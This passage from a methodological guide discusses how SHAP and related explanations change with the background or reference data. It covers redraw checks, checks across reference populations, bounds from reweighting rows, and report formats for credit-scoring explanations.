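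In one unusually unstable case from the German Credit data, the model gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no two of the five runs produced the same top three features. Savings status had the highest median attribution but ranked anywhere from first to fourth, and no feature was in the top three in more than three runs. For a typical applicant in the same data, three features stayed in the top three in at least four runs.

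On Give Me Some Credit, the rankings could vary more for confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) than for those near 0.5. A likely reason is that only 6.7% of borrowers in these data had serious payment problems, so most predictions may be low and close to the average, leaving small attributions with small gaps between them. Hwang and colleagues consider this reason plausible but unproven.

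To judge whether a difference was large, they compared it with one of two randomised baselines. For Euclidean distance, they used a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly divides a fixed total of 0.4 among the features while favouring a few of them. For rankings, they used the Mallows model, which slightly shuffles a common ranking. The probability of a shuffled ranking is proportional to $q^m$, where $m$ is the number of feature pairs in the opposite order to the common ranking and $q$ was 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. They counted a difference as large if it exceeded the corresponding baseline's lowest value across its settings.

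With 100 background rows, almost no pairs exceeded the Euclidean threshold, while many exceeded the threshold for the top three features. Hwang and colleagues conclude that Euclidean distance can hide instability. That is true, as the four-feature example shows, but their two thresholds are not equally strict. The top-three threshold was below 0.5, so replacing a single feature exceeded it. For Give Me Some Credit, their formula gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.125, but the average distance between an explanation with 100 random rows and one with the full training data was only 0.006 to 0.010. An explanation could therefore change a lot relative to its own size without coming near the threshold. For a single explanation, it is more useful to compare the change with the gaps between its own feature attributions.

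The researchers caution that their explainer seeds did not control the sampling of coalitions. For Kernel SHAP, this mainly affects German Credit, where the explainer used at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions. On the other three datasets, the budget covered every coalition, so the background draw probably accounts for nearly all the disagreement. They also note that the yardsticks depend on assumed parameters and that the ten pairs for each case are not independent, because they all come from the same five runs.

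Explanations of Hentschel's digit classifier changed less. He redrew a background of 100 images 1,000 times and kept everything else fixed, including the coalition sampling. The attributions of the 64 pixels had an average rank correlation of 0.96 between draws. The lists of the ten most important pixels overlapped by 92%, so on average just under one of the ten changed.

The two studies measure different things. An overlap of 92% is possible even if the top ten changes slightly in most pairs of runs, and Hwang and colleagues would count every such pair as a disagreement. One changed pixel hardly matters in a heat map of a digit, but one changed reason does matter in a letter that gives an applicant only three or four. The tolerance should therefore depend on how people will use the explanation, and the analyst should set it before running the check.

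### What a larger background achieves

In an appendix, Hwang and colleagues varied the number of background rows from 25 to 1,600. On Give Me Some Credit, with the same neural network and random rows, the share of pairs whose top three features differed fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. By the standard error formula, 16 times as many rows should cut the noise to a quarter. The disagreement fell by less, and the remaining changes probably involve features that are nearly tied.

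The two small datasets were also explained with all the training rows as the background. On Diabetes, the disagreement then fell to about zero. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still had different top threes for the two neural networks. Every run used the same 790 rows, so the remaining disagreement cannot come from the background and is presumably coalition noise. If the table is small enough, repeating the explanation with all its rows is a good way to separate the effect of the background from coalition noise.

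Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, found that larger backgrounds give steadier explanations. They trained a small neural network on 31,442 of 44,918 intensive care admissions to predict which patients would die. They then drew 100 backgrounds of each size, from 100 to 1,000 rows, and used each one to explain the network's predictions for the remaining 13,476 admissions.

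Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of about 13 in total, and by a factor of between 5 and 23 for individual variables. The total reduction is close to the factor of 10 that the standard error formula predicts.

The researchers also ranked the variables by total attribution over all the admissions, split each ranking into quarters, and compared the quarters between draws. The average Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical sets, rose from 0.87 to 0.92. A stricter score that requires neighbouring variables to appear in the same order rose from 0.43 to only 0.64. The broad groups of important and unimportant variables were therefore much steadier than the exact order.

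Variables at the top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than those in the middle. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, since a variable in the top quarter can leave it only by moving down, while one in a middle quarter can leave by moving up or down. The rankings summarise thousands of admissions, so they may not show how stable one patient's explanation is. Yuan and colleagues used one dataset and one model, and did not identify an ideal background size.

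They recommend the largest background that the analyst has time to run, and suggest timing a pilot run with 100 rows, since running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. An analyst explaining a single decision can use a larger background than the large experiments suggest. Hwang and colleagues needed 24 hours for 9,000 loan cases, or about ten seconds per case. With 1,600 rows, one applicant's explanation would take under three minutes on the same hardware.

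### Cluster centres that repeat well but miss the target

Some backgrounds pass a redraw check because they hardly change between draws. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations based on 100 cluster centres varied much less from run to run than those based on random rows. They then compared both with explanations that used the full training set as the background.

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations that used cluster centres as the background were an average Euclidean distance of 0.026 to 0.051 from the full-background explanation, depending on the model. With random rows, the distance was 0.006 to 0.010. The top three features differed from those under the full background in 78% to 90% of comparisons with cluster centres. For the decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres, 16% with compressed backgrounds (real rows selected to match the full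 table) and 6% with random rows.

The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison. For some neural networks, the model outputs implied by the two sets of explanations did not match exactly, so part of the difference between the explanations may have another cause.

Explanations that use cluster centres as the background vary little between runs because the algorithm finds similar centres every time. But the centres are distributed differently from the data, so these explanations differ from the full-background explanation in much the same way on every run. If the full data give a feature an attribution of 0.10, random backgrounds might give 0.08, 0.11 and 0.12, while cluster centres give 0.15 three times. An analyst who chose the method with the least variation would then choose cluster centres, even though their attributions are furthest from the full-data value.

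Compressed backgrounds have less of this problem, but they don't remove the noise. On Give Me Some Credit, they reduced the share of pairs with different top features from 42.9% to 32.0%. But on German Credit and Diabetes, they produced slightly more disagreement about the top feature than random rows did.

The analyst should therefore compare explanations from any shortened background across draws and against the explanation from the full table. If the full table is too large, a random sample several times the size of the shortened background can replace it, though this sample has its own standard error.

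Hentschel proposes a background of real rows whose predictions are close to average. This avoids random draws, but he points out that it removes only the noise from drawing the background. A different training sample would still produce different reference rows, so to test such a method, the analyst has to resample the training data and repeat the selection.

The noise also remains when every background has nearly the right average prediction. When Hentschel tried simulated images whose predictions were close to the average, the top-ten overlap between draws rose only from 92% to 93%.

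### Measuring how far apart the features are

A measure published in August 2026 compares features with one another instead of comparing whole explanations. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* proposes running an explainer many times and estimating a smooth distribution for each feature's attribution. The distance between two features with distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}.$$

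The distance between two features' distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which every pair among its top $k$ features has a distance of at least 0.9. A lender could use $k$ to decide how many reasons it can rank reliably.

The threshold of 0.9 nearly matches the two-standard-error rule for choosing $K$ if the two features' attributions vary independently and are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs. A distance of 0.9 then corresponds to a gap of about $2.67\sigma$, which is 1.9 standard errors of the difference between the attributions.

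The measure can understate how stable the order of two features is when their attributions vary together. Suppose feature A's attribution is 0.02 above feature B's in every run, but both move up and down by 0.05 between runs. Their distributions overlap heavily, so the order looks unreliable even though it never changes. Taking the difference within each run avoids this.

The researchers explained 50 cases from each of four datasets, 50 times per case. SHAP had more separable rankings than LIME in most comparisons, and on two datasets its separability was a perfect 1 because its attributions were practically identical in every run. Both explainers used the same background data, and the researchers probably did not redraw it between runs, given how little SHAP's attributions varied. The perfect score therefore does not show how SHAP would respond to a new background. To use separability in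 a redraw check, the analyst has to draw a new background for every run.

The number of runs made little difference in most of these tests, but on one dataset five runs made the features look more separable than they were. The paper also notes that an explainer that always returned the same arbitrary numbers could get a perfect score.

### When every redraw agrees on the wrong comparison

Close agreement between redraws shows that the sample is large enough for the population it came from, but not that this population is the right one for the question. If it is the wrong one, a larger sample only gives a more precise answer to the wrong question.

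In the credit example, the applicant's income gets an attribution of +20 points against all applicants and −20 against approved ones. Suppose she wants to be compared with all applicants, but the analyst draws the background from approved ones, whose incomes have a standard deviation of 10 thousand. The per-row attributions have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the standard error of their average is 2 points with 100 rows and 0.2 with 10,000.

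The explanation would show her income lowering her score in every redraw. Repeatedly redrawing from the approved applicants could not reveal the mistake, because no redraw would include the applicants the bank turned down.

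## Testing the explanation against other plausible populations

A redraw check takes every sample from the same table, so more redraws cannot show how the explanation would change with a different table. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) shows that the choice of reference group can change the sign of a result even without sampling noise. The paper examines the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which divides the gap between two groups' averages into a part explained by the groups' characteristics and an unexplained part. One example uses body mass index to explain a gap in blood pressure, and the exact relationship between the two measures is known for each group. The unexplained part is negative with one group as the reference and positive with the other.

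### Running the population check

The population check has four steps:

1. Write down the question and list every population that would be a defensible reference for it, before computing any attributions.
2. Explain the target point against each population, with the same model, settings and random seeds, and with enough rows to keep the redraw noise small.
3. Turn the main explanation into separate statements about the sign of a feature, the leading feature, or the order of two features.
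4. Record which populations support each statement.

The populations on the list should all suit the same question. If an applicant asks why her predicted risk is higher than other applicants', the list might include this year's applicants, those of the past three years, and those who applied for the same type of loan. It should not include approved applicants, because comparing her with them answers a different question, as in the loan and goalkeeper cases. If "successful applicants" in a question could mean either people who repaid or people the model would approve, the list should include both groups.

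*RelShap* notes that skewed or manipulated background data can distort SHAP explanations. Someone could pick a reference set that makes a feature look unimportant, so a reviewer should choose their own.

A difference in attribution between two populations is meaningful only if it is larger than the noise. Suppose a feature's attribution is +0.02 against one population and −0.01 against another, each with a standard error of 0.02. The difference of 0.03 is about one standard error of the difference (0.028), so it is not evidence of a reversal.

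Lemhadri and colleagues give figures from real credit data that show why the statements need separate records. They computed SHAP values for one borrower's predicted probability of repaying well, using a model made of boosted trees and two different baseline rows:

| Feature | First baseline | Second baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Months since last credit inquiry | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| External risk score | −0.17 | −0.24 |
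| Months since oldest account opened | −0.12 | 0 |
| Accounts ever 60 days late or worse | +0.024 | +0.031 |

With both baselines, the external risk score lowered the prediction and mattered more than the age of the oldest account. The last inquiry mattered most only with the first baseline. Two whole populations would probably differ less than these two single rows do.

The leading feature can also stay the same while its sign changes. If income gets +20 points against one population and −20 against another, and no other feature gets more than 15 points in either direction, income is the leading feature in both.

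### SHAP values over a whole range of populations

A list covers only the populations someone thought of. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues instead calculate the lowest and highest SHAP values a feature can get anywhere in a specified range of populations (*The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2024). They consider models that accept (1) or reject (0) a case using features that are also 0 or 1, and they assume the features are independent. A population is then defined by the probability that each feature is 1.

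In the smallest example, the model accepts a case if at most one of three features, $x$, $y$ and $z$, is 1. The features could be warning signs on a loan application. The target has none of them, so the model accepts it.

The value of a coalition is the probability of acceptance when the coalition's features are 0 and the others vary at random. The effect of learning that $z$ is 0 depends on what is already known:

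| Already known | Increase in the probability of acceptance | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $p_z(p_x + p_y - 2p_xp_y)$ | 1/3 |
| $x$ is 0 | $p_yp_z$ | 1/6 |
| $y$ is 0 | $p_xp_z$ | 1/6 |
| $x$ and $y$ are 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is the SHAP value of $z$:

$$\phi_z = \tfrac16\,p_z\,(3p_x + 3p_y - 4p_xp_y).$$

With $p_x = p_y = \tfrac12$, changing only how common $z$ is gives these values:

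| Share of cases with $z = 1$ | SHAP value of $z$ | SHAP value of $x$ and of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The feature $z$ moves from last place to first, although the model and the target are the same. Lacking a warning sign sets this applicant apart more when most other applicants have it.

Each hybrid input uses each feature only once, so no probability in the formula is squared. The SHAP value is therefore a linear function of any one probability when the others are fixed, and it reaches its extremes at the ends of that probability's interval. Applying this to each probability in turn shows that the lowest and highest SHAP values occur at corners of the region, where every probability is at one end of its interval.

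For example, let $p_x$ lie between 1/3 and 1/2, let $p_z$ lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and let $p_y$ be 1. The SHAP values of $z$ at the four corners of this region are 0.139, 0.148, 0.278 and 0.296, so its *SHAP interval* runs from 0.139 to 0.296. No population in the region gives a value outside this interval.

Overlapping intervals do not show that the order of two features is uncertain. In the warning-sign model, subtracting the formula for $x$ from the formula for $z$ gives

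$$\phi_z - \phi_x = \tfrac12\,p_y\,(p_z - p_x),$$

so $z$ ranks above $x$ whenever it is the more common warning sign and $p_y$ is not zero. Suppose $p_x$ is between 0.40 and 0.50, $p_y$ between 0.20 and 0.80, and $p_z$ between 0.55 and 0.60. The SHAP interval is 0.12 to 0.19 for $x$ and 0.14 to 0.23 for $z$. These overlap, yet $z$ ranks first in every population in the region. To test an order, the analyst should compute the difference between the two features at each corner and check whether its sign changes.

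The number of corners doubles with each added feature, so eight features have 256 corners and 30 have more than a billion. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a SHAP value can reach a given threshold is NP-complete even for decision trees, for which a single SHAP value is quick to compute when features are independent. Unless P equals NP, no method can solve every such problem in polynomial time. It is equally hard to decide whether the sign of a feature's SHAP value can change, or to check that one feature always ranks at least as high as another. These results describe the worst case, so a model with few features may be easy to check.

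### How secure the rankings were for California housing

Cifuentes and colleagues tested the method on 20,640 records of California housing with eight features. They converted each numerical feature to 0 or 1 according to whether it was above its average, and trained a decision tree to predict whether the median house value was above average. The tree was right 80% of the time.

To set the range for each feature's probability, they drew five samples of the data and calculated the share of ones in each. The range was the median of the five shares, plus or minus their standard deviation. They then computed the SHAP values for 20 randomly chosen cases at all 256 corners and repeated the experiment with samples of different sizes.

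Even when each sample contained 12.8% of the data, the choice of population could change the full ranking of the eight features in 10 of the 20 cases. The ranking of the top three features was more stable. With samples of 6.4%, it could change in four cases.

In one case, with samples of only 0.4%, median income and closeness to the ocean were always the top two features. Closeness to the ocean came first at 252 of the 256 corners and median income at the other four. The corners are extreme combinations, not equally likely populations, so these counts don't give the probability that median income ranks first. With samples of 6.4%, closeness to the ocean always came first.

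The ranges in this experiment come from sampling noise, so the experiment resembles a redraw check more than a population check. It shows that even fairly large samples can leave a full ranking uncertain, but it doesn't show how much rankings differ between populations, such as two years or two regions. To use the method for a population check, the analyst can set each feature's range from its lowest to its highest share among the listed populations.

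Assuming that features are independent is a more serious limitation. Latitude and longitude are clearly related in California, where the coast runs from north-west to south-east. In the product model, two background sets with the same values in each column, but combined differently, gave a feature opposite signs. A method that describes a population by one share per feature cannot detect that change. Some corners may also combine shares that no real population has.

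Converting income to "above average" or "below average" also discards most of the information in it. Cifuentes and colleagues name features with more than two values as a natural next step. Allowing features to depend on each other is harder, because under some simple dependent distributions, computing even one SHAP value is intractable for trivial models.

### How far reweighting the rows can move an attribution

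For interventional SHAP, an analyst can run a simpler check with any model and any kind of feature. The check is a consequence of the averaging theorem, not a published test. It changes the population's mix of cases by changing the weight $p_k$ of each per-row attribution in the average, within these limits:

$$0 \le p_k \le \frac{c}{K}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k = 1.$$

Under the limit $c$, no row may count for more than $c$ times its equal share. The attribution is highest when the rows with the highest per-row attributions get the maximum weight until the total weight reaches 1. That takes $K/c$ rows, so the highest possible attribution is the mean of the highest fraction $1/c$ of the values, and the lowest possible attribution is the mean of the lowest $1/c$.

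Suppose ten background rows give a feature these per-row attributions:

0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0, −0.05, −0.10, −0.40

Their mean, 0.05, is the feature's SHAP value. With $c = 2$, the attribution can range from −0.10, the mean of the bottom five, to 0.20, the mean of the top five. This range includes zero, so the sign could change. The attribution can reach zero once $c$ is about 1.22.

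These extremes leave out half of the rows. A milder version also requires every row to keep at least $1/c$ of its equal share. Each extreme then gives $c$ times the equal share to the highest (or lowest) $1/(c+1)$ of the rows and $1/c$ of it to the rest. For the ten values and $c = 2$, the range narrows to between −0.06 and 0.15, which still includes zero.

Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the same mathematics to test whether the average effect of a treatment holds in different parts of a population. Their work suggests reading $c$ in terms of subgroup size. The range for $c = 2$ covers every subgroup that makes up at least half of the reference set, and for $c = 4$, every subgroup of at least a quarter. In the example, the sign is secure only for subgroups containing more than 82% of the rows.

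The listed populations can help set $c$. If one of them is a subgroup that makes up 40% of the reference set, $c$ has to be at least 2.5 to include it. If the populations differ only in the share of self-employed applicants, which is 10% in one and 15% in another, $c = 1.5$ is enough. Jeong and Namkoong also recommend trying a range of subgroup sizes and finding the size at which the conclusion changes.

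A larger sample reduces the redraw noise but not this range. If the per-row attributions follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the range for $c = 2$ is the mean plus or minus about $0.8s$. In Merrick and Taly's bicycle example, the per-row attributions for the hour of the day had a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. Under the bell-curve assumption, doubling the weight of some rows could therefore move the attribution by about 100 rentals in either direction. A change in the mix of hours could easily reverse the sign of the average, even though the full test set had given a precise estimate of it.

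If all the per-row attributions have the same sign, no reweighting of those rows can reverse the sign of their weighted average. The analyst should check the smallest and largest values first, since they may be enough to rule out a reversal.

To test the order of two features, the analyst should apply the check to the difference between their attributions in each background row, as in the calculation of how many background rows a ranking needs. If one feature has the larger attribution in every row, no reweighting of the rows can reverse the order.

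Reweighting has the same blind spot as redrawing, because it cannot add cases that the reference set does not contain. Return to the applicant who earns 50 thousand, with a score that rises by 2 points per thousand:

| Reference set | Mean income | Standard deviation | Attribution of income | Range for $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 thousand | 15 thousand | +20 | −4 to +44 |
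| Approved applicants | 60 thousand | 10 thousand | −20 | −36 to −4 |

The ranges assume that incomes follow a bell curve. If she wants to be compared with all applicants, the check passes the wrong reference set and fails the right one. The reweighting check can therefore add to the list of populations but not replace it.

### Restricting the check to realistic changes

Allowing every row's weight to change separately is a severe test, because the worst case can involve reweighting rows that have nothing in common except their attributions. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) warns that very small shifts can usually reverse the sign of a statistic if any kind of shift is allowed, and recommends restricting the shifts considered.

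Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, propose a measure of how small a shift is needed to bring an average to zero. Applied to per-row attributions, which they did not study, it is

$$s = \min_{\lambda}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\lambda\,\phi_i(x;\,z^{(k)})}.$$

A value near 1 means that a tiny shift in the weights can bring the average to zero, and a value of 0 means that no reweighting can. For the ten attributions above, $s$ is 0.97. In the closest set of weights that gives an average of zero, the row with −0.40 gets 1.67 times its equal share and the row with 0.30 gets 0.72 times. Gupta and Rothenhäusler treat values of $s$ above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but say the threshold should depend on how much change one expects. If the attributions follow a bell curve, an $s$ of 0.6 corresponds to a mean about one standard deviation from zero.

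The s-value provides information that ordinary significance tests miss, as Anscombe's quartet shows. These four small datasets have nearly identical regression results, with a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.00217 in each, but their s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0.

Their second version of the measure lets only the distribution of a chosen variable change, while cases that share a value of that variable keep their relative weights. For SHAP, this means averaging the per-row attributions within groups and then changing the groups' shares. Suppose the ten rows above divide as follows:

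| Group | Per-row attributions | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Six employees | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0, −0.10, −0.40 | 0.017 |
| Four self-employed applicants | 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 | 0.10 |

Any mixture of the two groups gives an attribution between 0.017 and 0.10. The attribution therefore stays positive if only the share of self-employed applicants changes, although arbitrary reweighting could change its sign. In practice, group means from so few rows would be very noisy, so each group needs enough rows to keep the standard error small.

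The analyst should choose grouping variables, such as region, year or loan type, for the same reasons as the populations. If the result changes sign for one variable but not for others, the analyst knows which feature of the population to establish more carefully.

### SHAP intervals that hold the background fixed

Some recent methods also report a range for each SHAP value, but the range does not reflect uncertainty about the population. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a tree's explanations would change if its training data had included a few more cases with unknown outcomes. If 20 of the 60 training cases in a leaf are positive, the leaf predicts 20/60. With one more case, it would predict either 20/61 or 21/61. The method finds the lowest and highest SHAP values that such changes can produce, while keeping the tree's splits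 and the background distribution fixed.

For one patient whom a decision tree classified as not diabetic, adding two cases gave attributions ranging in size from 0.133 to 0.141 for blood glucose and from 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index. Either could rank first, but both were well above the range for age, 0.053 to 0.073. This supports naming glucose and body mass index as the two main reasons, as long as the background is the right one, because a different background could change all three ranges.

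Zhu and colleagues also point out that two features may reach the ends of their ranges under different conditions, so a ranking test should compare both features under the same conditions. They leave a detailed study of such tests to future work.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a neural network's exact SHAP values. These bounds limit the calculation error for a given background, but not how much the values would change with another background.

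ERI-D, a version of the score from *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measures how much the average explanation changes when the distribution of the inputs being explained shifts slightly. A perfect score of 1 means the average did not change. ERI-D therefore helps monitor a model whose users change over time, but it does not test one person's explanation against another reference population.

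### The same check for LIME and RbX

LIME has no per-row attributions to reweight, so the analyst has to build a new explainer for each population. According to LIME's documentation, the explainer takes its information from the table in `training_data`, or from summary statistics in `training_data_stats` if the user supplies them and binning is on. The statistics include each feature's mean, standard deviation and category frequencies. This option could help when another lender will share summary statistics but not its customers' records.

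The kernel width, the number of samples and the random seed should stay the same for every population. To imitate the reweighting check, the analyst can duplicate the rows of each subgroup in turn, rebuilding the explainer each time. This finds the worst case only among the subgroups tried, because sorting the rows identifies the extremes for SHAP but not here.

LIME can also miss differences between populations that matter for SHAP. If LIME doesn't bin numerical features, two populations with the same means and standard deviations for those features give the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if those features' values occur in different combinations.

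For RbX, the analyst replaces the context points, keeps the range of close predictions fixed, and records whether each escape distance is finite, which direction is shorter, and how the features rank. The analyst should leave out one subgroup at a time rather than double its weight, because a second copy of a context point changes almost nothing. If leaving out a subgroup changes a feature's distance from finite to infinite, the feature's apparent importance depends on that subgroup.

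A change in the ranking may come only from the way RbX scales the features, as it did for income and credit history in the earlier credit example. Running the check again with the same standard deviations for every population shows whether this is the case.

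## What to report, and what to do when a check fails

An explanation usually makes several statements, and a failed check rarely undermines all of them. If the attribution of loan size changes sign between two populations, "missed payments raised the predicted risk" may still hold against both. Zhu and colleagues similarly sort the apparently important features of one case into robust and fragile ones for tree models. After a failed check, the analyst should decide which statements to keep, reword or withdraw.

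### Responding to each failure

| What the analyst finds | Response | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The reference set lacks plausible values or combinations | Get better data, or withdraw the affected statements | Drawing more rows from the same source |
| Attributions vary widely between redraws | Use more rows | Picking the clearest run |
| Two features nearly tie | Report them as a group | Ranking them by the third decimal place |
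| A sign or order changes between populations | State each comparison separately | Averaging the explanations |

When coverage is poor, the analyst may need to withdraw only some of the numbers. If a feature gets zero because it never varies in the reference set, the report should mark it "not assessed", since readers will take a zero to mean the model ignored it. If poor coverage affects the main reasons and no better data exist, the analyst should not give a ranking. A lender still has to give rejected applicants reasons, so repeated failures of this kind are a reason to use a simpler model, such as an additive one, for which impossible hybrid inputs do no harm.

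More rows reduce the noise from drawing the background, but not the noise from sampling coalitions. When Hwang and colleagues tested a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, using 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions, the top three features differed in 78% to 84% of the pairs of runs. The experiment could not separate the two kinds of noise, so an analyst with this many features should use more background rows and more coalitions, or group the features first. Switching to conditional values is not a remedy, because they measure something different and, on the Diabetes data, a conditional method raised the share of pairs with identical top threes only from 77% with ordinary SHAP to 84%.

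Some near ties are not worth resolving. Suppose loan size gets +0.030 and length of credit history +0.029, and the per-row difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.10. Separating them by two standard errors would take 40,000 rows, and the applicant would learn only that loan size mattered a tenth of a percentage point more. Saying that they contributed about equally is more useful. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) similarly warns that wide, overlapping intervals make important features hard to tell from noise. Overlap alone does not prove a tie, though.

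*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) notes that some researchers combine the results of disagreeing explanation methods to make them more robust. When an attribution changes sign between two populations, though, averaging its SHAP values against the two gives the attribution against a reference set drawn half from each. In the earlier income example, +20 and −20 would average to zero, which is correct for a mixed group that wasn't part of the question.

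Sarpong and Commey propose a short procedure for investigating disagreement between methods, which also works when two analysts get different results for the same case:

1. Confirm that both explanations use the same model output and the same features.
2. Compare how they treat absent features and which baselines they use.
3. Measure each explanation's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
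4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps do not account for the difference.

If a researcher deliberately chooses two different reference populations, they already differ at step 2, so their explanations can differ without contradicting each other. Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the baseline as a failure only if the researcher does not state the baseline or claims that the result is canonical.

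### When one headline explanation is enough

Hwang and colleagues argue against presenting a single SHAP run as the explanation. A single headline can still be defensible if it meets four conditions:

- The analyst chose its reference population before computing any attributions.
- The coverage check found no gap that could change its statements.
- Each statement holds in the redraws.
- Each statement also holds for the other defensible populations, or else names its comparison.

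The main finding can be reported without a full ranking, because the data may support "missed payments were the main reason" without supporting any order among the next seven features. The reported attributions should come from all the redraws combined. If the draws are equal in size and the explainer evaluates every coalition, averaging the attributions across draws gives the same result as one explanation that uses all their rows.

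### What a reader needs to see

Sarpong and Commey's checklist, published in July 2026, has ten items, numbered R1 to R10, for studies that use attributions. Hwang and colleagues propose a table for a single case that gives each feature's median attribution over five runs, the range of its attributions, the range of its ranks and the number of runs in which it made the top three. Neither covers everything that a reader needs in order to judge the choice of reference points:

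| What the reader needs | Sarpong and Commey | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The question, in words | No separate item | Not included |
| The reference population | R3 | Outside the table |
| How the analyst drew the rows, and how many | R3 and R7 | Outside the table |
| The average reference prediction | Not included | Not included |
| How the explainer filled in absent features | R4 and R5 | Outside the table |
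| Result of the coverage check | R10 asks for known risks, not a measurement | Not included |
| Result of the redraw check | R7, where feasible | The main content |
| Result of the population check | Not included | Not included |

Reporting the average reference prediction takes one line and lets the reader check that the attributions add up. Two more of Sarpong and Commey's items belong in any report: the exact output (R1), which shows whether +0.08 is in probability or log-odds, and how the analyst defined and grouped the features (R2).

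A report can complete all ten items and still omit the noise from drawing the background. In Sarpong and Commey's own example, a credit model's explanation uses 1,000 reference samples from the training distribution, and the entry for R7 reads "exact computation; no sampling error". Unless those 1,000 rows were the whole training set, that entry leaves out the noise from drawing them. R9 calls for a stability score, but the suggested scores test changes in the input, not in the reference points.

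The repeated-run table shows this noise. For one German Credit applicant, the number of existing credits had a median attribution of 0.004, but one run gave it 0.084, and its rank varied from second to eleventh. The median alone would not have shown this variation. Medians also may not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average reference prediction, so a report should give means as well.

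Hwang and colleagues place a feature in the "stable core" if it makes the top three in at least four of five runs. They offer this rule as an illustration, not a validated threshold. It is lenient, because a feature with a 60% chance of making the top three in any one run would still pass about one time in three.

Neither proposal has evidence from use. Sarpong and Commey describe their checklist as a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and illustrate it with two short examples. Hwang and colleagues leave how to communicate variability to non-experts for future work.

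### A report for one invented applicant

The lender, the applicant and all the numbers in this example are invented. The applicant wants a car loan, and car loans are larger than most of this lender's loans.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why is this applicant's predicted risk higher than other applicants'? |
| Prediction | A 0.31 probability of default |
| Reference population | All 40,000 of this year's applicants, including those the lender turned down |
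| Rows | Five random draws of 1,600 whole rows, with no row used twice |
| Average reference prediction | 0.12 |
| Absent features | Filled in from the background rows, using all 256 coalitions of eight features |
| Coverage check | Passed. At least 500 rows in each draw differ from the applicant on each feature. No similar real row exists for 8% of hybrid inputs and 6% of held-out applicants. |
| Redraw check | Passed. The top three features kept their order and signs in all five draws. |
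| Population check | Failed for loan size, passed for the two leading features |

The attributions behind the last two entries are:

| Feature | This year's applicants | Range over five draws | Past three years' applicants | This year's car-loan applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.090 | +0.086 to +0.094 | +0.094 | +0.086 |
| Share of available credit in use | +0.052 | +0.049 to +0.055 | +0.055 | +0.049 |
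| Loan size | +0.030 | +0.028 to +0.033 | +0.033 | −0.014 |
| Length of credit history | +0.017 | +0.015 to +0.019 | +0.016 | +0.018 |
| Income | −0.012 | −0.014 to −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.006 |
| Other three features together | +0.013 | +0.011 to +0.015 | +0.013 | +0.017 |
| Total | +0.190 | | +0.200 | +0.150 |

After the redraw check alone, the analyst might have written:

> Missed payments, high use of available credit and the size of the loan raised this applicant's predicted risk, in that order.

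Loan size made the top three in all five draws, so it would also have entered Hwang and colleagues' stable core. But its attribution is 0.044 lower against car-loan applicants, far more than the variation between draws. After the population check, the conclusion becomes:

> Missed payments and high use of available credit were the two main reasons, in that order, in comparisons with all three groups of applicants. The size of the loan raised the predicted risk compared with this year's applicants as a whole, but lowered it compared with other car loan applicants.

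A short letter could include only the first sentence. If the letter also gives loan size as a third reason, it should state that this reason comes from a comparison with all applicants.

The redraw check could have failed if each draw had contained only 100 rows. Suppose the per-row difference between loan size and length of credit history has a standard deviation of 0.10. Their gap of 0.013 would then have a standard error of 0.010, and which of them ranked third would sometimes change between draws. The wording would have to be "two main reasons, followed by loan size or length of credit history". About 240 rows per draw would be enough to settle the order.

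### Whether readers can use the extra information

Reporting intervals and multiple comparisons may confuse the people who receive explanations. *Why do explanations fail?* cites several user studies in which disagreement between explanations confused people and lowered their trust. But it also warns that a dishonest practitioner can choose whichever explanation justifies an unfair decision, and withholding the alternatives would make that easier.

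Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, tested intervals on attributions by analysing responses from 131 people who judged wines with the help of a model. The intervals came from imprecise measurements of the wine, not from reference points. Showing the intervals raised the average time per decision from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds but did not significantly raise or lower decision quality, trust or confidence. People with less tolerance for uncertainty gave scores further from the model's when they saw the intervals.

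In an interview, one participant saw an attribution of −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0. She had expected a positive attribution, so she used the interval to justify raising her own score by a full point. A sentence such as "the data do not show whether this raised or lowered the score" would probably be harder to misuse. The model's scores were good in every case, so the experiment could not show whether intervals protect people from misleading explanations.

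Wang and colleagues also tried shrinking the attributions of uncertain features, which increased trust. They recommend reducing uncertainty before showing it. If the noise comes from the background, the analyst can reduce it by adding background rows, which doesn't change what the attributions mean.

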